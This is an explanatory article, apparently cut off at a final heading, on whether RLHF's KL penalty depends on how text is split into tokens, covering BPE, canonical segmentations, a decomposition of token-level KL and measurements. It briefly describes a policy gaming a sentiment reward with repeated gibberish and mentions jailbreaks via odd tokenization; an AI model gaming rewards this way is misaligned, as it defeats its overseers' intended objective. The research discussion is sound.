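# Does the KL penalty in preference training depend on tokenization?

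## What the KL penalty measures and what a tokenizer does

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it generates a response by sampling from this distribution. RLHF makes the responses that people prefer more probable. Most versions also penalize the model for moving away from the model it started as. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

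Training software computes the KL divergence over tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. People read strings of characters, and the same string can be split into tokens in many ways. If the penalty depends on how the string is split, then part of it reflects something readers can't see. To find out whether this happens, we need an exact definition of the penalty and a fairly exact description of the tokenizer.

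### The objective

The usual form of the penalty for pretrained language models goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed people four continuations of a passage and asked for the best one. From these choices they fitted a reward model, a second network that gives each response y a score r(y). Then they trained a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to write responses that score well. The model in training is the policy, written π, and the fixed model it should stay close to is the reference model, π_ref. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, training looks for the policy that maximizes

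E[r(y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref)

where E is the average over responses that the policy itself writes, and β sets the price of drift. The divergence is also an average over the policy's own responses:

KL(π || π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The difference in the brackets is the log-ratio of the response. It is positive when the policy gives y more probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives less. Its average over responses sampled from the policy is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because the samples come from the policy, the penalty is largest when the policy often produces responses to which the reference model gives almost no probability.

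KL is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when they trained for vivid description and 10 nats when they trained for cheerfulness, on continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical continuation (in the geometric mean) is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. They reached these targets with a feedback rule that raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per step. With a rule like this, an error in measuring the KL directly changes the strength of the penalty.

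### Why the penalty is there

Ziegler and colleagues also tried training without the KL penalty. They took the reward from an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews, and the policy reached a score equivalent to 99.97% positive by responding to unrelated passages with the same line, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" When they added a bonus for randomness, the policy produced different gibberish.

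The text there stopped being English, and the policy found an input on which the classifier's score was meaningless. The penalty addresses both problems. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, so its scores can be trusted only near that range. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) lists two purposes for the penalty, preserving what the reference model knows and reducing reward hacking (the exploitation of errors in the reward). Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give nearly the same two purposes, with fluency in place of knowledge.

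However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy under the KL penalty still maximizes the same flawed reward, only within a smaller region around the reference model. The penalty limits the damage without correcting the reward.

Not everyone still uses the KL penalty. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that most RLHF implementations include one as of 2026. But *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, also by Lambert, reports that recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents often drop it. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. Rewards in such training often come from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct, which Lambert considers much harder to over-optimize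 than a learned reward model. The penalty therefore matters most when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences.

### The policy that the objective asks for

The objective has an exact solution. Divide it by β, collect the logarithms, and it turns into −KL(π || π⋆) plus a constant, where

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best possible policy is π⋆ itself. In other words π⋆(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the form that Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, also use. Lambert's name for it is the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference model's probabilities, scale each one up according to its reward, and renormalize.

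This example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference model writes a dull response 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the reward is 0 for dull and 1 for cheerful. With β = 1, the best policy is cheerful 23% of the time, at a KL of 0.07 nats. With β = 0.25, it is cheerful 86% of the time, at a KL of 1.58 nats. A response with probability zero under the reference model would stay at zero however large its reward, because the formula multiplies by π_ref(y).

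### From whole responses to single tokens

There are infinitely many possible responses, so nobody can compute the KL by going through them all. Amini and colleagues see no reason to expect an efficient exact method for neural language models either. What makes the penalty workable is that these models write one token at a time. The probability of a response with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is a product of next-token probabilities:

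π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · π(y₃ | y₁ y₂) · …

By the chain rule of probability, the probability that the policy or the reference model gives a response is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The last factor is the probability of a special token that ends the response. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Suppose the policy gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.4, the reference model gives them 0.01, 0.5 and 0.1, and both give the end token the same probability. The ratios for the three tokens are 2, 1 and 4, and the ratio for the end token is 1. Their product is 8, so the log-ratio of the response is 3 bits, or about 2.08 nats.

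That is one response, and the KL is an average over responses. Fix the tokens written so far, call them the context c_t, and average over the next token alone. The result is an ordinary KL divergence between two next-token distributions. It has only as many terms as the vocabulary has tokens, so a computer can evaluate it exactly. Adding up the positions gives

KL(π || π_ref) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(· | c_t) || π_ref(· | c_t) ) ]

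where the dot stands for the whole next-token distribution. Tang and Munos state this identity for language models. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, draw the practical conclusion: a trainer can charge for the whole response at the end or charge token by token along the way, and the expected total is the same as long as later tokens count as much as earlier ones. The contexts in the sum come from the policy's own writing, so an early token affects the later terms by deciding which contexts come up at all. In practice trainers do not compute even this sum in full. They sample some responses and estimate the KL from the tokens in them, and there are several estimators for the purpose.

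None of these formulas specifies whether y is a sequence of tokens or the text those tokens decode to. In the training software, y is a sequence of tokens, and the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over token sequences is the token-level KL. If y is the decoded text instead, the same formula gives the string-level KL. The difference between the two is the segmentation term, the part of the penalty due only to how text is split into tokens. The two can differ only if some string corresponds to more than one token sequence, which depends on the details of the tokenizer.

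### Byte-pair encoding

The most common tokenization scheme in current language models is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage introduced it in 1994 as a data compression algorithm that repeatedly replaced the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with a single unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words into pieces.

BPE builds its vocabulary from a training text. It splits the text into single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one new symbol everywhere, then counts again and repeats. In a small example in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the first merge joins "t" and "a" into "ta", and the second joins "ta" and "l" into "tal". In an example in *A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023), five merges produce units such as "pick", "pickl" and "ed". Frequent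 words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, many of which include the space in front of a word.

This counting produces an ordered list of merges. To tokenize a new string, the encoder splits it into bytes and applies the merges in order of priority until none fits. This process is deterministic, so each string gets exactly one token sequence, called its canonical tokenization. The decoder joins the tokens to recover the string.

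The canonical tokenization is not always the one a person would guess. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples from GPT-2. GPT-2's encoder splits "Thing" into `T|hing`, although `Th` and `ing` are also tokens, because the merge that makes "hing" comes before the merge that makes "Th" in the merge list. Once "hing" exists, the "h" can no longer join the "T".

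### One string, many segmentations

Encoding a string and then decoding it always returns the same string, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result can return a different sequence. For example, `Th|ing` becomes `T|hing`. This process is called retokenization, and Vieira and colleagues use it to test whether a token sequence is canonical. A sequence is canonical if retokenization leaves it unchanged, and non-canonical otherwise. Retokenization can even make a sequence longer, as when the two tokens `Th|inging` become the three tokens `T|hing|ing`.

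A segmentation of a string is any way of splitting it into tokens from the vocabulary. *LangMAP* (2026), a paper on adapting tokenizers to individual languages, uses the term this way and calls the encoder's output the canonical segmentation and all others non-canonical.

GPT-2's canonical tokenization of "Hello, world" is `Hello|,| world`, which has three tokens. Another segmentation, `Hell|o|,| world`, has four. The string has 12 characters and therefore 11 places to cut, which would allow 2,048 segmentations if every possible piece were a token. Many pieces are not, but Vieira and colleagues still count hundreds of segmentations. They also find that the canonical one is the most probable, as one would expect of a model trained only on canonical tokenizations. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) report in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* that, given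 that a text begins with "Hello, worl", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.982 to the canonical segmentation and 0.0000225 to the one with `Hell|o`, a factor of roughly 44,000. The smaller probability is not zero because standard models give every token some probability in every context, so every segmentation has some chance of being generated.

The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, as both *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) and *The Tokens Remember* (2026) point out. For example, GPT-2 has tokens for "the", "th", "he" and each single letter, so the word "the" has four segmentations: `the`, `th|e`, `t|he` and `t|h|e`. A text that contains "the" ten times has at least 4¹⁰ segmentations, over a million, from that word alone.

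The probability that a model writes a given string is the sum of the probabilities of all the string's segmentations into tokens. The string-level KL compares these sums, whereas the token-level KL compares the probabilities of individual segmentations.

### Bytes and bits per byte

Token counts are an awkward measure of length because the same text can be three tokens under one tokenizer and four under another. Length in bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer. A byte is eight binary digits, and UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web, uses one to four bytes per character. A plain English letter takes one byte and an emoji typically takes four, so "Hello, world" is 12 bytes long.

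Compression research measures the information in a text in bits. If a model assigns a text probability p, the text carries −log₂ p bits, which is about the size of the file an ideal compressor would produce using that model. Dividing by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte. If a model assigned "Hello, world" a probability of 1 in 4,096, the 12-byte string would carry 12 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A log-ratio is the difference between two such quantities, so drift from a reference model can also be expressed in bits per byte.

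### Three questions about invariance

"Does the KL penalty depend on tokenization?" is really three questions, because training software works with three different quantities.

- **The total.** Does the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, over complete responses, have a different value when it compares token sequences than when it compares strings, or when the tokenizer is a different one?
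- **The sampled estimate.** A trainer draws a response and computes a log-ratio from its tokens. Would the same text, cut differently, have given a different number?
- **The average per token.** Many methods and many training logs divide by the number of tokens. Does the result change when the same text takes up more tokens or fewer?

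## The standard case: policy and reference share a tokenizer

The policy and the reference model usually start as copies of one model, so they use the same tokenizer. The token-level KL can still be larger than the string-level KL, because the policy can come to differ from the reference in how it splits strings into tokens as well as in which strings it writes.

### Separating the string from its segmentation

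Let y be a token sequence and s the string it decodes to. Every token sequence decodes to exactly one string, so the probability of y has two factors:

π(y) = π(s) · π(y | s)

Here π(s) is the probability that the policy writes s under any segmentation at all, and π(y | s) is the share of that probability that belongs to the segmentation y. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, use the same factorization to study how models react to unusually tokenized prompts. The reference model's probability splits up in the same way. Divide one by the other, take logarithms, and the log-ratio of a response becomes a sum:

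log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = log [π(s) / π_ref(s)] + log [π(y | s) / π_ref(y | s)]

The left side is what training software computes from the tokens. On the right, the log-ratio of the string comes first, followed by a log-ratio that compares only how the two models cut this string. Averaging over responses sampled from the policy gives the central identity:

token-level KL = string-level KL + E[ KL( π(· | s) || π_ref(· | s) ) ]

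The segmentation term on the right is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's distributions over segmentations of a string, averaged over strings the policy generates.

The identity is an instance of the chain rule for KL divergence, which also turns the KL of a whole response into a sum over tokens. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*: the KL between two joint distributions is the KL on one variable plus the expected KL on the other given the first. Here the variables are the string and its segmentation.

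A KL divergence is never negative, so neither is the segmentation term, and the token-level KL is at least as large as the string-level KL. The two are equal exactly when both models give the same segmentation probabilities for every string that the policy can write. The inequality also follows from the data processing inequality, which Arnon and colleagues list among their standard facts: applying the same map to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The tokenizer's decoder is such a map, and it removes any difference between the models that lies only in the token boundaries.

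When the equality condition holds, the segmentation log-ratio is zero for each single response, not just on average. A sampled log-ratio is then the log-ratio of the string, whichever segmentation the policy happened to produce. (An average per token can still change, because the same log-ratio gets divided by a different number of tokens.)

The condition doesn't require canonical output. Two models can meet it while both generating "Thing" as `Th|ing` 5% of the time. But if both models generate only canonical sequences, the condition holds automatically, and the total KL doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Two pairs of models with the same string distributions would have the same total KL, even if one pair used a vocabulary of whole words and the other used single letters.

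### A toy example

Suppose the policy and the reference model can write only the strings "ab" and "c", and both write each string half the time. The vocabulary has the tokens `ab`, `a`, `b` and `c`, so "ab" has two segmentations. When they write "ab", the reference model uses the single token 98% of the time and `a|b` 2% of the time, while the policy uses each segmentation half the time.

| Response | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio (nats) |
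|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" as one token | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.67 |
| "ab" as two tokens | 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.22 |
| "c" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A reader could not tell these models apart, and the string-level KL is 0. The token-level KL is 0.25 × (−0.67) + 0.25 × 3.22 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.64 nats. The identity gives the same number, because the KL divergence between a 50/50 split and a 98/2 split is 1.27 nats and "ab" comes up half the time. A response made of ten such choices would have a token-level KL of 6.4 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in one experiment, so a policy like this one would exceed that target even though its distribution over text is the same as the reference's.

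The sampled estimate also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If the policy generates "ab", the trainer records −0.67 or 3.22 nats depending on the split, although the log-ratio of the string is 0.

The size of the segmentation term depends heavily on the direction of the disagreement. A policy that always wrote "ab" as one token would have a term of only 0.01 nats, while one that always wrote `a|b` would have 1.96. The term is large when the policy often uses a cut that the reference model hardly ever makes. For example, with GPT-2 as the reference model, a policy that always cut the greeting in "Hello, world" as `Hell|o` would have a term of about 10.7 nats, because GPT-2 gives that cut a very small probability.

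The case where segmentation adds little to the KL penalty is also the more familiar one, because the encoder produces only canonical sequences and models learn from those. Vieira and colleagues prove a related result. Let Z be a model's canonicality rate, and build a second model by giving every non-canonical sequence probability zero and scaling up the rest. The KL divergence from the true distribution of text, which they assume to be canonical, then falls by exactly −log Z. Their algebra works for any canonical distribution, so it also applies to a policy that writes only canonical sequences. In the toy example, the reference model has Z = 0.99, so the divergence falls by 0.01 nats. This nearly equals the segmentation term, but differs slightly because removing `a|b` also lowers the probability of the string "ab" from 0.5 to 0.495.

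### What the best policy does with segmentations

The toy policy changed how it split text into tokens for no reason. If the reward depends only on the string, an optimal policy would not do this.

The assumption is realistic for many training runs. In the example code of Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a book-length guide to training language models, the trainer decodes each response to text before the reward model scores it. Two segmentations of the same string then get the same reward, r(s). The best policy under the token-level penalty is

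π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(s)/β) / Z

where Z is once again the normalizing constant. Every segmentation of s has its reference probability multiplied by the same number, exp(r(s)/β)/Z. Adding up the segmentations gives the probability of the string:

π⋆(s) = π_ref(s) · exp(r(s)/β) / Z

Now divide the first formula by the second. The exponential and Z cancel, which leaves

π⋆(y | s) = π_ref(y | s)

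The best policy therefore splits each string into tokens exactly as the reference model does, so its segmentation term is zero. A trainer who could compute string probabilities and apply the penalty only to those would get the same distribution over text, π⋆(s).

In the toy example, let the reward be 1 for "ab" and 0 for "c", with β = 1. The best policy writes "ab" 73% of the time, and still writes it as `a|b` in 2% of those cases. Its token-level and string-level KL are both 0.11 nats.

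The identity leads to the same conclusion and also covers policies that are not optimal. Suppose we keep a policy's string probabilities but replace its segmentation probabilities with those of the reference model. The average reward stays the same because it doesn't depend on segmentation. The string-level KL also stays the same, but the segmentation term drops to zero, so the objective improves by β times the old segmentation term.

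*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. This makes the result intuitive, because evidence about the string alone gives no reason to change the relative probabilities of its segmentations.

### Before training is finished

The proof shows that the segmentation term is zero at the optimal distribution, but a real training run stops before reaching it. The term is also zero at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are identical. Between those two points, it is not guaranteed to be zero.

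We can compute one training step exactly in the toy example, with the policy starting as the reference model and the same reward as before. A language model produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalizes these scores to get probabilities. The gradient of the average reward with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With a step size of 1, the logit of `ab` rises by 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245 and the logit of `a` rises by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Both tokens lead to the same string and the same reward, but the logit of `ab` rises more because `ab` is more probable. After the step, the policy splits "ab" 1.6% of the time instead of 2%.

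The KL penalty doesn't prevent this first step, because its gradient is zero when the two models are identical. From the second step on, it pulls the segmentation probabilities back toward the reference's. The disagreement is also tiny, about 0.0005 nats for each "ab". In practice, though, training uses a sample of responses, which can shift the segmentation probabilities in either direction. If a well-rewarded "ab" is sampled as `a|b`, the update makes `a|b` more probable.

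Even the text that a partly trained policy writes can depend on tokenization. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, prove this for a simplified model that stores its logits in a table with one row per prefix. Their smallest example has four strings, "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". A coarse tokenization treats each string as one token, while a fine one treats each letter as a token. Both models start with the same distribution over strings, and each takes one training step on a sampled "ab".

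In the coarse table, all four strings share one row. The step moves the logit of each unsampled string in proportion to its probability, so "ba" and "bb" move by different amounts unless they are equally likely. Suppose "ba" has probability 0.3 and "bb" has 0.1. A step of size 0.5 lowers the ratio between them from 3 to about 2.7. In the fine table, that ratio comes from the row for texts beginning with "b". Sampling "ab" does not use this row, so the ratio stays at 3.

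Dong and Qin then show that no reweighting of the steps can fix this, whether the weights come from token probabilities, response length or clipping. Whenever "ba" and "bb" have different probabilities, the two tables agree after the step only if neither has moved. The result requires the full gradient, including the part that lowers the unsampled options. It is consistent with the proof about the optimum, because with a string-only reward and a KL penalty, both tables have the same best string distribution but approach it along different paths.

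### Shared parameters

A neural network uses the same weights to produce the next-token distribution for every prefix, so a change that improves one response also alters others. A reward that depends only on the string can therefore change segmentation probabilities as a side effect. The network may also be unable to represent π⋆ exactly. The best policy it can reach may then segment text slightly differently from π⋆ in exchange for a better fit to the text itself.

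Dong and Qin measured how much splitting tokens changes training updates in real networks. They used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a model trains on sampled responses and a program checks the answers. From the same checkpoint, they computed one update on a batch of responses as sampled and another on that batch with some tokens split in two, keeping the text and rewards the same. They compared the resulting change in the update with the change from using a different batch. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did. With a third of the tokens split, the ratio was 0.945.

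The displacements also shared a direction across batches, so they could accumulate over a training run instead of averaging out. But Dong and Qin measured this shared direction only within single checkpoints, not over the course of a run.

This is good evidence that weight updates depend on segmentation, but weaker evidence about the KL penalty. The experiment measured distances between parameter updates rather than between distributions over text, and its default objective had no KL term. The experimenters also split far more tokens than are segmented differently in ordinary pipelines.

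### Rewards and limits that count tokens

The proof also fails if the reward itself depends on the segmentation. The best policy then has

π⋆(y | s) ∝ π_ref(y | s) · exp(r(y)/β)

so it prefers whichever cuts earn more. Suppose a trainer wants longer answers and adds a bonus of 0.1 per token, with β = 0.05. Writing "ab" as two tokens earns one extra bonus, which multiplies its relative weight by e², or about 7.4. The share of `a|b` rises from 2% to 13%, and each "ab" now adds 0.14 nats to the penalty. Here the segmentation term is no accident of incomplete training. A perfectly trained policy would have it too.

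A length limit can have the same effect. Roitman's worked example allows responses of up to 512 tokens. A 510-token response fits, but if the policy splits three of those tokens in two, the same text needs 513 and its ending is cut off. The reward then depends on how the policy splits the text into tokens if it depends on the ending, as it does when a program looks for a final answer.

An entropy bonus can also change how the policy segments a string. Roitman's version of PPO, a common training algorithm, adds a small reward for keeping the next-token distribution spread out. Over a whole response, the entropy of the tokens is the entropy of the string plus the average entropy of its segmentation, so the policy can earn part of the bonus by varying how it splits the same string into tokens. With an entropy weight of α on whole responses, the best segmentation probabilities become proportional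 to π_ref(y | s) raised to the power β/(β + α). Roitman uses 0.05 for the KL penalty (β) and 0.01 for entropy (α). Applied to whole responses, these settings would raise the share of `a|b` from 2% to 3.8%.

The identity also assumes that responses come from the policy's own distribution, but Roitman samples at temperature 0.7, which makes probable tokens more probable and improbable ones less so. In the toy policy, the first token is `ab` or `a` with probability 25% each, and `c` with probability 50%. The policy gives the strings "ab" and "c" the same probability, but at temperature 0.7 "ab" comes up only 43% of the time because its probability is divided between the tokens `ab` and `a`.

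### Do words in more pieces cost more?

Splitting a word into more tokens does not increase its total KL penalty if the probabilities of the strings are held fixed. Roitman's guide includes the opposite claim in a box on common pitfalls, warning that "rare words split into more subwords get higher total KL penalty". The claim sounds plausible because a word in three pieces has three chances to add to the sum.

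Suppose the policy gives a rare word a probability of 0.002 and the reference model gives it 0.001. If the word is a single token, its log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the word is split into three pieces, the policy might give them probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, and the reference model 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. The products are still 0.002 and 0.001, and the log-ratios of the pieces are 0, 0.69 and 0, which add up to the same 0.69 nats.

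The same is true of the KL itself, which averages over all the words the policy might have written. Suppose the next word can be "cat", "axolotl" or "axon". The policy's probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reference model's are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If each word is one token, the KL is 0.071 nats. If "axolotl" and "axon" both begin with the token `ax`, the KL at the first token falls to 0.044 nats, because that token can only be `cat` or `ax`. After `ax`, the KL between the two models' next-token probabilities is 0.131 nats. The policy produces `ax` 20% of the time, so this adds 0.026 nats on average, and the total is again 0.071. Any KL that a later token contributes is part of what the whole-word token would have had.

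The warning holds in one sense, because the same two models can give different total penalties for two segmentations of the same word, as the toy example showed. The difference is the segmentation log-ratio, which can have either sign, and splitting a word into more pieces does not systematically increase the penalty.

Another remark in the same box counts against the claim. Roitman writes that the real choice of a word happens at its first token, and that the later pieces are "largely deterministic". If the policy gives a later piece a probability of 0.999 and the reference model gives it 0.998, its log-ratio is about 0.001 nats, so extra pieces of that kind would add very little to the KL penalty.

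Measurements of trained models mostly support this. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares next-token distributions before and after RLVR on competition mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded and symmetric measure related to KL. In a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with DAPO, a recipe with no KL penalty, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence. With the more conservative SimpleRL recipe, the figure was over 98%. The model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions. The tokens at changed positions included common function words and words used in reasoning, as well as rare vocabulary.

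*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mathematical text. It measures how much reinforcement learning changes the log-probability of each token in a model's most probable continuation. The size of this change has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the model's uncertainty at that token, and the more uncertain half of the tokens accounts for 99.8% of the total change.

These results cover tokens in general, so they apply to word pieces only if the later pieces of a word are predictable, and Roitman gives no figures on that. Even if they are, training could still change them, because DAPO changed some predictions that the original model was confident about.

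There are still several ways in which split words could have a higher total KL in practice:

- Training may change the probabilities of rare words more than those of common ones. Rare words also have more pieces, so the number of pieces would go along with a higher KL without causing it.
- A network with shared weights may drift a little at every position. If each prediction picks up 0.01 nats, a word in three pieces picks up 0.03. The string probabilities are then no longer fixed, because a model with a different tokenizer would have drifted differently.
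- The policy and the reference model may disagree about how to cut long or unusual words, which adds to the segmentation term.
- Some estimators apply a curved function to each token's log-ratio before adding up. Log-ratios of 1 and −1 cancel in a plain sum, but their squares do not.

By itself, a higher average KL for split words would fit any of these causes. Separating them would require comparing words that have the same probability but different numbers of pieces. Roitman's own PPO recipe uses the mean KL per token, so a nearly certain extra piece usually makes the penalty smaller.

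### The same decomposition in the training loss

Wolf and colleagues arrive at a similar identity from a different problem. They want models to behave the same way however a prompt is tokenized, because an attacker can sometimes get a model to answer a harmful request by tokenizing it differently. One possible defence is to train on randomly tokenized text. Their two propositions describe how this affects the training loss, depending on whether the model predicts or reads the randomly tokenized text.

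Proposition 1 covers the text to predict. Let X be a string from the training data, and let q(· | X) be the distribution from which the tokenizer draws a segmentation T. An ordinary tokenizer puts all the probability on the canonical one. For a model P, the average loss over tokens is

E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(· | X))] + E[KL(q(· | X) || P(· | X))]

where H is entropy. The loss on the tokens is thus the loss on the strings, plus the randomness of the tokenizer, plus a KL divergence between the tokenizer's cuts and the model's. The KL is zero only when the model reproduces the tokenizer's distribution for every string. The entropy remains even then, so random cutting raises the lowest loss that any model can reach.

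If the tokenizer cuts "ab" each way half the time and the model assigns those cuts probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the loss for each "ab" is 1.97 nats above the string loss. Of this, 0.69 is the tokenizer's entropy and 1.27 is the same KL as in the toy example, with the tokenizer replacing the policy and the model replacing the reference model. The KL penalty has no such entropy term because a KL divergence already subtracts it. Random cuts therefore raise the training loss even for a perfect model, but they add to a KL penalty only if the policy and reference model cut differently.

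For an ordinary tokenizer the entropy is zero, so the remaining excess over the string loss is the average of −log P(canonical | X). This excess comes from any probability the model assigns to non-canonical segmentations.

In Proposition 2 the random cuts are in the prompt. The continuation stays canonical, and only its tokens count towards the loss. Write Z for the prompt's string, T_Z for its random segmentation, X for the continuation and c(X) for the canonical tokenization of X. The loss is then

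E[−log P(c(X) | T_Z)] = H(X | Z) + E[KL(μ(· | Z) || P(· | T_Z))] + E[−log P(c(X) | X, T_Z)]

where μ is the true distribution of continuations. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains for anyone who knows the prompt. The KL measures how wrong the model is about the continuation as a string, and the last term is the cost of non-canonical continuations. Both can reach zero, so the lowest possible loss is the same as with canonical prompts. The tokenizer's entropy does not appear because the cuts in the prompt contain no information about what comes next.

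Like the proof about the optimal policy, this describes the ideal result of training. In practice, how the input is split into tokens does affect a network's predictions. Wolf and colleagues split single tokens at 526 positions across twenty sentences and measured how well the base model OLMo-2-7B predicted a fixed continuation. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats and the largest increase was 4.02 nats, but 39% of the splits lowered the loss.

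A policy conditions each token on the ones before it, so an unusual cut near the start of a response can change the probabilities of everything after it. If the cut changes the reference model's probabilities differently, that difference also enters the segmentation log-ratio in the KL penalty, even at words far from the cut.

The propositions also predict which kind of training leads a model to produce non-canonical tokens. Wolf and colleagues tested this with StochasTok, a method that splits tokens at random. A model trained with heavy splitting in both prompts and answers produced non-canonical tokens at a rate of 0.42. When only the prompts were split, the rate stayed below 0.001.

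## How often models write text in non-canonical tokens

The segmentation term is close to zero if the policy and the reference model both put nearly all of each string's probability on the canonical tokenization. Some researchers estimate how much of an existing text's probability is on its canonical tokenization. Others sample text from a model and count how often retokenizing it changes the tokens.

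### Existing text

Models put almost all of the probability for common words on the canonical tokenization. Llama 2's vocabulary allows 52 segmentations of "Tokens", and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports that the canonical one, `Tok|ens`, gets 99.6% of the probability. For rare words, the canonical tokenization can get much less. Google's Gemma gives 47.4% to the canonical ` tong|uel|ess` and 51.8% to the more natural ` tongue|less`. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization gets only 0.04%, and one other tokenization gets 99.48%.

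A penalty can be calculated from these shares. If a policy always writes a string canonically, its segmentation log-ratio for that string is −log of the reference model's canonical share, or 0.004 nats for "Tokens", 0.75 nats for "tongueless" and 7.8 nats for "Hypnopaturist".

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained language models on English and German news, then scored up to 128 segmentations of each test document. On English news, counting the extra segmentations lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) from 22.62 to 22.56 at best. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were further from the training data, it fell from 179.20 to 175.87. These reductions are about 0.3 nats per hundred words of news and 1.9 nats per hundred words of abstracts.

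Cao and Rimell used a tokenizer that, unlike BPE, assigns its own probabilities to segmentations. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) extended the measurement to BPE models in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, using the smallest GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model BLOOM on sequences of 800 tokens. The gap in the table is the extra information, in bits per character, that a text appears to carry when only its canonical tokenization counts. The third column converts this gap into nats. The last column gives the share of blocks, which are roughly words, that were non-canonical in the segmentations Chirkova and colleagues sampled.

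| Model and text | Gap (bits per character) | Nats per 1,000 characters | Non-canonical blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.0028 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.0050 | 3.5 | 0.9% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 0.0204 | 14.1 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 0.0307 | 21.3 | 4.2% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.0008 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| BLOOM, Urdu | 0.0088 | 6.1 | 1.8% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 0.0163 | 11.3 | 3.5% |
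| BLOOM, Python code | 0.0029 | 2.0 | 1.3% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.0059 | 4.1 | 2.2% |

BLOOM's gap is smaller on French, which was plentiful in its training data, than on Basque, which was scarce. But language isn't the only factor, since GPT-2's gap on English tweets is larger than BLOOM's on Basque. Long and rare words seem to be part of the cause. GPT-2 put more than 99.9% of the probability on the canonical tokenization in 90% of the blocks from Wikipedia, but less than half in 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine".

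Chirkova and colleagues conclude that the gap is usually below 0.5% of the total, so the canonical probability is good enough for most evaluations. A KL penalty is more sensitive to this error because it is a difference between two large log-probabilities, and an error of 0.5% in one of them can be a large part of that difference. If a policy wrote only canonical tokens and its texts resembled Wikipedia, the segmentation term would be about 3.5 nats per 1,000 characters with GPT-2 as the reference. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a total KL of 6 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, or roughly 100 characters, for which the segmentation term would be about 0.35 nats.

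The true gaps may be somewhat larger than these figures, because both studies estimate the string's probability from a limited number of segmentations, and the logarithm of such an estimate is too low on average.

### Why exact summation is hard

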